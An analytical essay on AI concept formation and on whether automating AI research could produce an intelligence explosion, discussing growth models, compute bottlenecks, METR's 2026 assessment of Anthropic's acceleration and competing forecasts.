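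Training on more data, even 20 billion tokens, did not lead the model to learn gravity. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) found that the network's design mattered. When the network could use only the most recent positions, it began to represent forces instead of fitting whole orbits. This is a good sign for concept learning, but the researchers knew in advance that Newton's laws need only the planets' present state.

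Programs designed for discovery have gone further. *AI-Newton* (2025) describes a system that starts with no knowledge of physics and studies simulated experiments with balls and springs, whose data include measurement errors. It defines new quantities and looks for laws that connect them. On average it found about 90 concepts, such as mass, and about 50 general laws, such as Newton's second law and the conservation of energy.

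This is evidence against the strongest form of the barrier, because a program used measurements to form concepts that nobody had given it. But people had chosen the experiments, and the simulated world followed Newton's laws exactly, so there were simple concepts to find. All the important concepts were also already known. In *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026), a system that looked for shorter descriptions of events also rediscovered known concepts, in this case basic actions that the AI researcher Roger Schank had defined. "Mail", for example, combines a change of ownership with a change of place.

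### LeCun's case for world models

Yann LeCun, a 2018 Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks the problem is that language contains too little information. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his argument that a four-year-old has learned more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot has from all the text online.

LeCun has often supported this with a rough calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry around 2 million bytes a second, so the child has received about 115 trillion bytes through vision. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which come to about 60 trillion bytes at four bytes per token.

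The comparison is weaker than it looks because video and text carry different amounts of information per byte. One moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, while a page of a physics textbook can condense a century of observations. Children born blind also learn to speak and reason normally, although they receive far less data. Like sighted children, they can act and find out what happens.

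LeCun's remedy is a world model, a system that predicts the consequences of actions. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports that his company, AMI Labs, is building one with a method called Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). One network turns video into a compact summary, and another predicts the next summary. The system does not have to predict every leaf on a tree, so it can learn which features matter. Because these features come from video rather than words, a successful world model would address the abstraction barrier more directly than a better chatbot would.

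In October 2026 LeCun repeated that the next breakthrough would come from such systems and not from larger language models, as Jo (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world*. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) quotes his main example, that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours while no car can yet drive itself everywhere. But the example is evidence about physical skill more than about forming concepts, and the teenager has already practiced seeing and moving for more than 15 years.

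On the same day, LeCun said in iNews24's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (2026) that AI only replays knowledge that people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. Models in those two fields also began with human text, but they could test what they produced. A lack of feedback may therefore hold AI back in other fields more than the limits of language do. World models could also help provide that feedback, as could the learning from experience that Silver and Sutton recommend.

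### New concepts and new combinations

A model trained on human text can certainly produce true statements that are not in it. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) relates this ability to "monofacts", facts that appear exactly once in the training data. The idea goes back to a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed for estimating how much one has not yet seen:

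$$\text{chance that the next item is new} \approx \frac{\text{items seen exactly once}}{\text{all observations}}$$

If a collector has caught 1,000 butterflies, and 50 of them are the only ones of their species in the collection, the next catch has about a 5% chance of being a new species. Similarly, if many facts appear only once in the training data (monofacts), many others are probably missing from it. In two families of models, those trained on data with more monofacts made more discoveries, though a new fact need not involve a new concept. Earlier work had linked monofacts to false statements, so a model that goes beyond its data will probably produce more discoveries and more false statements.

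Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, proposed a definition that separates the two. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the existing vocabulary, $\pi$ a candidate concept and $\mathcal{L}'$ the vocabulary with $\pi$ added. $L^B_{\mathcal{L}}(f)$ is the length of the shortest solution to task $f$ that a search with budget $B$ can find, and it is infinite if the search finds none. The concept has to pass two tests on a family of tasks $F$:

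$$L_{\mathcal{L}}(\pi)+\sum_{f\in F}L^B_{\mathcal{L}'}(f)<\sum_{f\in F}L^B_{\mathcal{L}}(f)$$

$$L^B_{\mathcal{L}}(f)=\infty \ \text{ but } \ L^B_{\mathcal{L}'}(f)<\infty \ \text{ for some } f\in F$$

The concept must save more than it costs to define, and it must bring some task within reach. Suppose ten problems each take 100 lines to solve. A definition of 50 lines cuts each solution to 20, so the total falls from 1,000 lines to 250. If an eleventh problem that was out of reach now has a solution too, the definition passes. (As written, one unsolved task makes the right-hand side of the first condition infinite, so it is more sensible to apply that condition only to tasks that were already solvable.)

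By this definition, a new concept can also be a combination of old ones. Mathematicians can define a derivative using only older ideas, but it still made many problems manageable. The objection that AI "only recombines" is therefore incomplete, because whether a combination counts as a new concept depends on what it makes possible.

Cao and Yang wrote in July 2026 that no current system could invent a concept as general as number without guidance. Mathematical results since then have included new constructions, and the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis almost certainly contains many new definitions. No one knows yet whether any of them will be useful for other problems.

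The evidence from biology is similar. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 models had designed new proteins, and that about 11% of the designs bound to their targets in laboratory tests. If each design has that chance independently, a laboratory that tests 20 has a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds. This is impressive because physical tests confirmed the results, not people's opinions. However, specialised biology models helped, and each design arranges familiar building blocks in a new sequence for a purpose people had chosen. A new concept would be something like a previously unknown principle of binding that also works for very different proteins.

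One could test a candidate concept as follows:

1. Choose problems from several fields before anyone has seen the concept, and fix a solver and its computing budget.
2. Let the solver attempt the problems with the existing vocabulary.
3. Let it try again with the new definition added.
4. As a control, replace the definition with an equal amount of other useful material in the old vocabulary, such as worked solutions.

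The definition is a new concept in the sense that matters if problems in several fields can be solved only with it. If it helps only with the problem it came from, it is a clever combination of existing concepts. Crediting the system with the invention also requires showing that the idea was not in its training data and that people did not pick it out from many candidates. The solver's final answers are not enough evidence that it used the concept. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) found that about 27% of the correct answers OpenAI's o3 gave to a set of visual puzzles relied on wrong or unintended rules.

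The test would miss concepts that only become useful later. Curved geometry was of little use to physicists in 1860, but Einstein later needed it for general relativity. Cao and Yang think AI may need some equivalent of curious researchers who keep pursuing ideas that seem useless.

### Waiting for experiments

A concept about the physical world also has to fit the world. Ding and Wang argue that crossing the barrier requires evidence that a candidate concept "carves the world at a real joint", which text alone cannot supply. Genewein and colleagues call the need for physical tests the embodied bottleneck. How serious it is depends on whether a computer can replace the experiment:

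| Question | Can simulation answer it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How air flows over a wing | Mostly | People know the equations and can solve them approximately |
| What shape a protein takes | Often | Models have learned from many measured structures |
| What the weather will be in two months | No | Small errors grow too quickly |
| Whether a new drug is safe over five years | No | Nobody can simulate a whole body accurately enough |
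| Whether a known law of physics is wrong | No | A simulation contains only the laws its makers put in |

More computing power doesn't always help. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements that are 1,000 times more accurate extend the forecast by only about 20 days. And no amount of simulation with Newton's equations would have revealed relativity.

Automated laboratories can speed up the remaining experiments. In 2020 researchers at the University of Liverpool described a mobile robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days and found a mixture of catalysts six times as active as the one it started with. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had directed an automated laboratory through more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. In both cases, people chose the quantity to improve.

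Judging whether something is new is harder to automate. In 2023 the team running the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, reported that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Chemists who re-examined the data argued that none of the compounds was new.

Robots cannot make cells divide faster or shorten a five-year study. If a discovery takes 20 month-long experiments, each depending on the result of the one before, it takes 20 months no matter how many laboratories are available. A better scientist might need only five experiments and finish in five months. A system could therefore be much faster than its builders, but not by the factor of thousands that is possible in purely digital work. Some slow problems would also keep it from meeting the definition of an ASI as a system that finishes ten years of expert work in one.

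All of this limits how fast a system can progress. It would limit how far the system can get only if more time and more experiments did not help. Some experiments, such as those that need a particle accelerator larger than the Earth, are impossible for machines and people alike, so they would not stop a machine from exceeding its builders. The abstraction barrier would limit how far a system can get if no amount of data let it form the concept it needed. AI-Newton makes that unlikely for simple mechanics, but nobody has yet shown that a general-purpose model can form a concept as important as energy from raw observations that people have not already organised.

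## Whether self-improvement speeds up or dies away

AI already does part of the work of making better AI, and people disagree about what will happen as it does more. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which better systems add to the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces still better systems. But each improvement uses up an idea that was relatively easy to find, so the next one takes more work. The loop speeds up only if the workforce grows fast enough to make up for the extra work.

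### The growth condition

Economists often describe the growth of a technology with an equation like

$$\frac{\dot A}{A}=c\,I^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

- $A$ is the level of software, meaning how much a system can do with a given amount of computing power. $\dot A/A$ is its growth rate.
- $I$ is the research input, the amount of work that researchers do.
- $\lambda$ measures how much extra researchers help. If $\lambda$ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.5 times as fast, because they partly duplicate each other's work.
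- $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If $\beta$ is 0.5, each doubling of $A$ makes the same researchers' progress about 29% slower.
- $c$ is a constant.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed amount of hardware. When the software becomes twice as efficient, developers can run twice as many copies, so $I$ grows in proportion to $A$. The growth rate is then proportional to

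$$A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

After each doubling of $A$, the next doubling takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long. Growth therefore accelerates only if $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$, which means the returns to research, $r=\lambda/\beta$, are greater than 1. $r$ is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

If the first doubling takes a year, two slightly different values of $\beta$ lead to very different futures:

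| | $\lambda=0.6$, $\beta=0.5$ | $\lambda=0.6$, $\beta=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research ($r$) | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | 0.93 times | 1.15 times |
| Time for the first ten doublings | 7.5 years | 20 years |
| Time for the next ten | 3.7 years | 81 years |

Taken literally, the first column implies infinitely many doublings within 15 years. That can't happen, because software efficiency has some limit, so $r$ must eventually fall below 1. But ten doublings are a thousandfold improvement, so a loop that later dies away could still change a great deal first. In the second column, progress never stops but keeps getting slower.

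### Estimates of the returns to research

If research input and software both grow at steady rates, $r$ is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research input, so researchers can estimate $r$ from historical data.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020), the best-known work on this, found that research was becoming less productive in nearly every field it examined. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Even so, chips improved so quickly that $r$ comes to about 5. For the productivity of the whole US economy, $r$ is only about a third. So ideas getting harder to find does not by itself settle whether self-improvement speeds up or dies away.

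Growth could still speed up with a low $r$ if AI can also produce more hardware. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) applies Bloom and colleagues' figure for the whole economy to a world in which AI does the work and people reinvest the proceeds in factories and machines. In that world, the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas prevents explosive growth only if doubling all the other inputs raises output by no more than about 60%. This loop would be slower, though, because factories take years to build.

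Neither of these figures is about AI software. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated the returns for several kinds of software and got values below 1 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for computer vision. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, calls their study the most detailed on the question but treats its results as inconclusive.

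In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that $r$ is probably above 1 for AI. In a follow-up the same year, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated $r$ at about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6 that includes both columns of the table above.

The data do not narrow the range for $r$ much. Ho's 80% range for the yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency runs from twofold to fiftyfold. If research input doubled every year, $r$ would be 1 at the low end and 5.6 at the high end. Some of the measured gain also came from better training data or appeared only because developers built larger models, so researchers' ideas do not account for all of it.

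It is also unclear what should count as a doubling of software. Research can make a system cheaper to run, or let it do things that no number of weaker copies could do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore gives the two kinds of gain separate returns. Davidson and colleagues published a new economic model of the loop in 2026. When Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham presented it that July in the *Notes* of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, the central question was still whether the feedback could sustain itself.

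### Whether computing power holds research back

Researchers have to test their ideas, which takes chips, but the simple equation counts only the thinking. If a million AI researchers share the chips that a thousand people used before, they may produce many more ideas than they can test.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, expressed this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily more labour can make up for a lack of computing power. If labour $L$ and computing power $K$ are equally important, the effective research input is

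$$R=\left(\tfrac12 L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+\tfrac12 K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

or $\sqrt{LK}$ when $\sigma$ is exactly 1. With $K$ fixed, extra labour multiplies the research input as follows:

| Increase in labour | $\sigma=0.5$ | $\sigma=1$ | $\sigma=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| 1,000,000 times | 2.0 | 1,000 | 250,000 |

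If $\sigma$ is below 1, extra labour can raise the research input only up to a ceiling, which is twice the original level when $\sigma$ is 0.5 and 16 times when it is 0.8. The condition for an explosion on fixed hardware therefore changes with $\sigma$:

- If $\sigma>1$, the condition is still $r>1$.
- If $\sigma=1$, it is $(1-\gamma)\,r>1$, where $\gamma$ is the share of computing power in research. With $r=1.2$, the share would have to be less than a sixth.
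- If $\sigma<1$, it is $\beta<0$, which means that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

They estimated $\sigma$ from the staff and computing power of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they counted all the computing power available for research, $\sigma$ was about 2.6, which means labour could easily replace chips. When they instead counted how many experiments the chips could support at close to the size of the leading models, $\sigma$ was close to zero. An intelligence explosion remains possible under the first estimate but is practically ruled out under the second.

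Which version is right depends on whether small experiments show what will work at large scale. They often do, and developers rely on this. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over an older design was about four times as large in a bigger experiment as in a small one, so researchers who ran only small tests would have underrated it. Data from four companies also can't show what would happen with a thousand times as much labour per chip, because no company has ever had that ratio.

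Training also takes time. If each new model needs a three-month training run, there can be only four generations a year, however quickly researchers have ideas. Developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run instead of improving the model. Davidson concluded in 2025 that training time would slow an explosion somewhat but probably not prevent one.

### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

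Until recently, most evidence about AI speeding up AI research came from the developers' own staff. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each added eight times as much code per day as before AI, but said this almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR used the same figure and standard economic assumptions to argue that coding agents alone had probably made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

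Surveys of staff are weaker evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied on one, it criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". People find it hard to judge how much AI speeds up their own work. In a METR trial with tools from early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower.

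"Four times as productive" can also mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict reading, in which the company would be equally happy keeping AI or giving it up and having its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Ryan Greenblatt, its author, thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful.

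The most thorough outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment for the work.

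Their main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. They compared how fast it had risen since October 2025 with its rise between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| AECI, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
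| AECI, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |

A speed of 1.9 means Anthropic made nearly two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure with other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

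METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also reported that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers had seen signs that it soon might.

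Outsiders cannot check these conclusions properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR listed what it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

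*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. The central estimate in the company's private report was a speedup of just under two times, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators there. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. METR agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

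### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more as follows:

1. Capability depends on both training compute and better algorithms. If each normally provides half of the progress and only algorithms speed up, they must improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms provide two thirds, the figure is 2.5. Cotra allows for uncertainty and uses 2 to 3.
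2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the experiments don't increase, labour must rise by the square of the gain, so by 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, so by now the increase in labour must be higher still, perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain. The agreement is encouraging, but each step depends on a rough assumption, and such self-reports have been wrong before.

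Karthik Tadepalli questioned the assumption that experiments did not increase. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas, a company has good reason to buy more chips to test them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a model by Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

$$(\text{labour})^{0.55}\times(\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

If AI multiplies labour by some factor and the company multiplies its research compute by the same factor, AI accounts for 55% of the resulting gain and the extra compute for 45%. AI's share of the acceleration then falls from METR's 80% to 44%. METR excluded faster growth in the compute used to train models, but not in the compute used for experiments.

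The calculation assumes that extra chips cost no more than the first ones, which is probably false when a company has to take them from customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) reports that AI would get the full 80% only if the cost of an extra unit rose about two and a half times with each doubling. It also quotes an Anthropic researcher who is now "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code", as one would expect if AI had removed the coding bottleneck and left chips as the next one.

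METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the work before METR reached any conclusion. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish figures on how it allocates compute and how much of its AI research is done by AI. If the figures separate compute used for experiments from compute used for training, they would help settle the dispute with Tadepalli.

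### What agents can do in AI research

OpenAI's November report *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied greatly with the kind of work. They were 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

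Researchers used the agents heavily. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some used as much as $23,000 worth. That is far more than a researcher's daily pay, although the AI costs OpenAI less than the list price.

These success rates are much lower than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that agents can complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length extrapolated from test scores. For the same models, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, the extrapolated length was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which was therefore about 12 minutes.

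Part of this gap probably comes from the tasks. Test designers choose problems that a program can grade, while researchers hand over work that may be badly described or even impossible. METR's *Notes* similarly report that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes by recent agents that passed the automatic tests of the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Naam's comparison has a weakness too, since it includes almost no data from Anthropic, which may be ahead of the others. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

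Writing code is only part of research. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, a benchmark developed with Jaffe, measured how well models choose experiments:

1. The model gets one of eight open-ended problems typical of AI research.
2. It designs an experiment, and a fixed coding agent carries it out and reports the result.
3. The model draws conclusions and designs the next experiment, until it has used 40 hours on a high-end chip or 120 hours have passed.
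4. Its score is compared with the best attempt by human experts, 24 of whom took part, at least two on each problem.

A model has twice the experimental taste of an expert if it reaches the expert's score with half the computing power. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of an expert's attempt. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's advantage could be small. This ability matters for the computing bottleneck because choosing experiments twice as well has the same effect as having twice the chips.

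The trend depends on how one measures it. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But their final scores still double about every 14.6 months. Both can be true if scores rise slowly towards the end of an attempt. Suppose an expert goes from 70 points after 20 hours to 75 after 40. A model that reaches 75 after 20 hours counts as twice as efficient, even if it finishes only two points ahead. The three-month trend may therefore exaggerate how quickly models are becoming better researchers.

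TasteVal also gives every model its research problem, so it doesn't test another part of taste, which is choosing what to work on. In Anthropic's own tests, models were still far from replacing a good researcher's judgment.

### Why a speed-up is not yet a self-sustaining loop

The pace of research can double without any feedback. Suppose AI makes every task it can do ten times as fast. By Amdahl's law, research as a whole speeds up 1.8 times if AI can do half of the work, 5.3 times if it can do 90%, and ten times if it can do everything. Progress accelerates while AI takes over more of the work, but this source of acceleration ends once AI does all of it. After that, research keeps getting faster only if $r$ is high enough and computing power does not hold it back.

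*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* defines a software intelligence explosion as technological growth whose rate keeps rising as the technology improves, while other inputs stay fixed. A temporary rise doesn't count, nor does a move to a higher constant rate.

METR's comparison is not enough to distinguish these possibilities. It covers only two periods, and Anthropic's inputs changed between them. The scores also come mostly from well-specified tasks with goals that people set. A company could become twice as fast at reaching such goals and still depend on its researchers to decide which goals are worth pursuing.

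There is some evidence for feedback, however. Because ideas get harder to find, research input has to grow to keep progress at a constant rate. Each time software efficiency doubles, the input must grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$, which is 1.8 if $r$ is 1.2 and 2.5 if $r$ is 0.75. AI on fixed hardware supplies a factor of 2. Anthropic seems to have kept up its faster pace for a year without hiring enough people to explain it, so AI's contribution must have grown. The growth may have come from each model improving the next, but also from agents taking over new kinds of work or having more chips to run on.

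### The case that the gains will fade

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad set out the general case against an intelligence explosion. He argued that sustained accelerating growth is an extraordinary claim for which Good, Chalmers and others had not given enough evidence. He also argued that ideas get harder to find and that any accelerating process eventually runs into a bottleneck, and pointed out that steady gains in chess, Go and weather forecasting have required exponentially more computing power.

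Thorstad's point about evidence was fair when he made it, and it still applies to long explosions, because nobody has measured $r$ over more than a small part of the range that such an explosion would cover. His point about performance is weaker, because it depends on the scale used to measure it. The same lead in Elo points always means the same chance of winning, so a player's rating can rise steadily while its chance of beating a fixed opponent soon approaches 100%. Self-improvement depends on how much research a system can do on the same chips, which neither Elo ratings nor forecast accuracy measures.

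In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building applications and getting people to adopt them. The later stages need feedback from real use, and in fields such as medicine, safety rules limit how quickly anyone can collect it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the effects on the economy and society to take decades.

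Slow adoption would not stop a self-improvement loop that runs inside a company's data centres, but it would be an obstacle if general capability required experience available only outside them, such as seeing what happens to patients after a treatment.

Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the 2024 estimates of returns to software research, is one of the better-known sceptics of an intelligence explosion. He has long argued that AI progress depends on computing power and data as well as on researchers' thinking. In a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast on 27 November 2026, he gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, but also about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

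### The case for rapid gains

Two weeks earlier, on 13 November, Patel had written that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

Some parts of AI research, such as making code run faster or predicting text better with the same amount of training, are nearly as easy to check as proofs. Patel's analogy is strongest for these. It is weaker for methods whose value appears only in a long and expensive training run, and for the step from AI research to every other field.

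Others reached earlier dates by extending the recent trend. Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Both calculations assume that nothing slows the trend, and a single year of data supports them less the further they extend.

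But recent forecasts have also been too cautious. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa published a simple model in which AI would do 99% of AI research by about 2032. That was nine months before METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled.

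Davidson and Houlden estimated that an explosion, if one started, would have a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one. These are judgments based on the same uncertain range for $r$, but they describe what many researchers mean by rapid gains more usefully than an infinite number of doublings does.

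In surveys of a much larger group, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely technological progress was to become more than ten times as fast within five years of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The answers stayed fairly stable across the surveys, published in 2018, 2022 and 2024, all before anyone had measured a doubling of progress inside an AI company.
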